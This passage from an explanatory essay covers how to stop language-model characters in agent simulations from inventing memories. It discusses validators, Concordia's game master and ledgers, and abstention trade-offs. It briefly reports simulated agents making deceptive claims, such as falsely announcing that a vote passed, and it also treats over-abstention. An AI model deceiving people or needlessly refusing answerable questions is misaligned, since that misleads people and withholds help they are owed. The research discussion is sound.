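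Even with good retrieval, the model may add details that aren't in the retrieved memories, so a designer can put a check between the reply and the memory store. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* recommends checking each step as soon as it is complete, so that an error doesn't affect the next one. It describes validators that compare claims with a text, search for evidence, run code to see if it works, or try an action in a simulated environment. Some systems combine several of these.

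If a check finds no support for the lunch, the software can delete the claim, generate another reply, or let Ana say it and label the saved entry "Ana said this, but no record supports it". Labelling would suit a designer who accepts the role-play view. The grandmother who taught Ana to bake could become part of her persona after review, but the wedding of Marco's sister would stay out until it was reconciled with Marco's own record.

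The quality of the check matters. In Xiong and colleagues' driving experiment, saving only plans that passed a check against the right answer helped, but saving plans that a language model approved was worse than saving nothing new. A lenient judge of Ana's recollections could likewise make her memory store worse than if nothing new were saved.

### Letting software decide what happened

The strongest protection is to take some decisions away from the character's model. Grounding means tying what an agent says or does to a record that it can't change just by asserting something. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a software library built around this idea.

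Concordia borrows the game master from tabletop role-playing games, where one participant describes the world and decides what the players' characters manage to do. An agent only states what it is trying to do. The game master decides the outcome, writes a statement of what happened, and tells the agents who could observe it. The game master also tracks "grounded variables", such as money, possessions or votes, and tells an agent when an action would break the rules for those variables.

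Suppose that Ana has 12 coins, Marco has 3, and she owes him 5 for carrying flour. On Wednesday, a payment might go like this:

1. Ana's model writes, "I give Marco the five coins I owe him."
2. The game master looks up where they are. Ana is in the bakery and Marco is at the market.
3. It rules that the payment can't happen and leaves the balances at 12 and 3.
4. It tells Ana that Marco isn't there, and her software saves this as a memory.

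The balances are kept in a ledger, a record of who owns what that no character can edit. If Marco walks into the bakery an hour later and Ana tries again to pay him, the balances change to 7 and 8, and both characters receive an observation of the payment. If Ana had only 4 coins, the payment would fail no matter how firmly she believed she had more.

Now suppose Marco never came in, and on Thursday Ana tells the neighbour, "I paid Marco yesterday." This is a false recollection, but the only action Ana takes is speaking, which the rules allow. The ledger still shows 12 and 3, so Marco can't spend the money. But the neighbour may believe her and tell others that the debt is settled. To block the sentence, the software would have to extract the claim about a payment and compare it with the ledger before the neighbour hears it.

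In Emergence World, the 15-day simulation, the software blocked any action whose conditions were not met, whatever the agent asserted. For example, agents had to be in the town hall to vote. But they could still say false things. One announced that a proposal had passed, although the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier.

Akkil and colleagues used the ledger to confirm afterwards that some agents' claims about their credits were false. But of the 81 possible deceptions that an automated classifier flagged across the five worlds, 17 were stories within the simulation that no log or ledger could confirm or refute. What Marco told Ana over a lunch that nobody logged would be impossible to check for the same reason.

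Simulations can track some feelings. Concordia lets designers write parts of an agent in ordinary code, such as a hunger component that tracks how many calories an agent has eaten and how recently. A simulated town could track tiredness the same way, and "he looked so tired" could then be checked against that record. Designers can do this only for states they thought to include, and a number for tiredness doesn't determine what Marco told Ana about it.

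The game master can also make things up. In Concordia, it is built like the agents, with its own memory and a language model that writes the outcome of each action. It might write, "Ana pays Marco, who tells her about his sister's wedding." The conversation would then be in the official record, and Ana would be right to remember it, even if Marco's persona doesn't include a sister. Only the parts that run on fixed rules, such as subtracting five coins, avoid this problem.

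### Leaving the model less to remember

Taillandier and colleagues recommend going further and keeping a character's memories, relationships and possessions in the simulation's own data. Their example, which they present as a hypothetical design, is a farmer deciding whether to irrigate during a drought. The software stores the farmer's debts, past harvests and water allowance. The language model supplies only three scores from 0 to 1: the farmer's attitude to irrigating, the pressure from neighbours, and how much control the farmer feels they have. The software combines the scores:

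intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × pressure + w₃ × control

The weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the intention is 0.67. If the crop needs 100 cubic metres of water, the farmer tries to take 67. If the legal limit is 50, the software allows only 50.

A farmer like this can't misremember last year's harvest, because the model never has to recall it. But the farmer also can't talk about the harvest, so the design suits a study of water use better than a game in which players expect to hear about Ana's week.

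Accurate bookkeeping can also make a simulation look more trustworthy than it is, which Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing". In an economic simulation, for example, every payment may balance while the agents bid and bargain in ways that make little sense. In Ana's town, the ledger might correctly show that she hired Marco for five coins, even though she hired him only because she falsely remembered that he had once worked for her. This supports the critics' warning that software can guarantee that an action is possible without making the behaviour behind it good evidence about people.

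### What prevention costs

A model that abstains more will sometimes abstain when its prompt contains the answer. Suppose people ask Ana 100 questions, her prompt contains the answers to 60, and a trained model correctly detects whether the answer is there 90% of the time. If it answers accurately whenever it correctly detects an answer, it will give 54 true answers, invent 4 and say "I don't remember" 42 times. In six of those 42 cases, the prompt contained the answer. A player may not mind six lapses, but 42 refusals in 100 questions could make Ana tiresome to talk to.

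Tang and colleagues' result shows that a better check reduces this drawback. A fuller record also reduces it. Some methods have a worse trade-off. Lamba and colleagues describe one that adjusts a model's activations while it writes. It raised scores on a truthfulness test by 32.6 percentage points but made the answers less helpful.

Checks also need computing power. If software uses one model call to write Ana's reply, one to extract its claims and three to check them, each reply takes five calls instead of one. If every call uses the same amount of computing power, the simulation needs five times as much. Researchers might then do fewer runs, which would make it harder to tell a stable result from an accident. Looking up a balance in a ledger takes almost no computing power by comparison, and most of the computing for training is done only once.

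For people who welcome invention, the main drawback of preventing false recollections is a flatter character. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats identity as fixed and may penalise a patient for a justified change of mood. Taillandier and colleagues cite research by La Cava and Tagarelli in which instruction tuning and preference training narrowed the range of behaviour across several open-weight models. They also cite work which found that pushing a model hard towards a distinctive role can produce a caricature.

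Preference training in simulated towns could have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues report that their trained characters divided their time much more like the human reference, but that reference came from annotators controlling characters through the same interface, not from observations of daily life. The share of time the characters spent coordinating events also rose from 8% to 36%. The engineers chose competent steps that advanced a character's goal, so a baker who forgot the party or got the day wrong, as real people do, would have looked like a mistake to correct. A designer who wants to keep such a character could apply the reward only to facts in the persona and the record, such as where Ana has lived, and not to her moods, opinions or ordinary forgetfulness.
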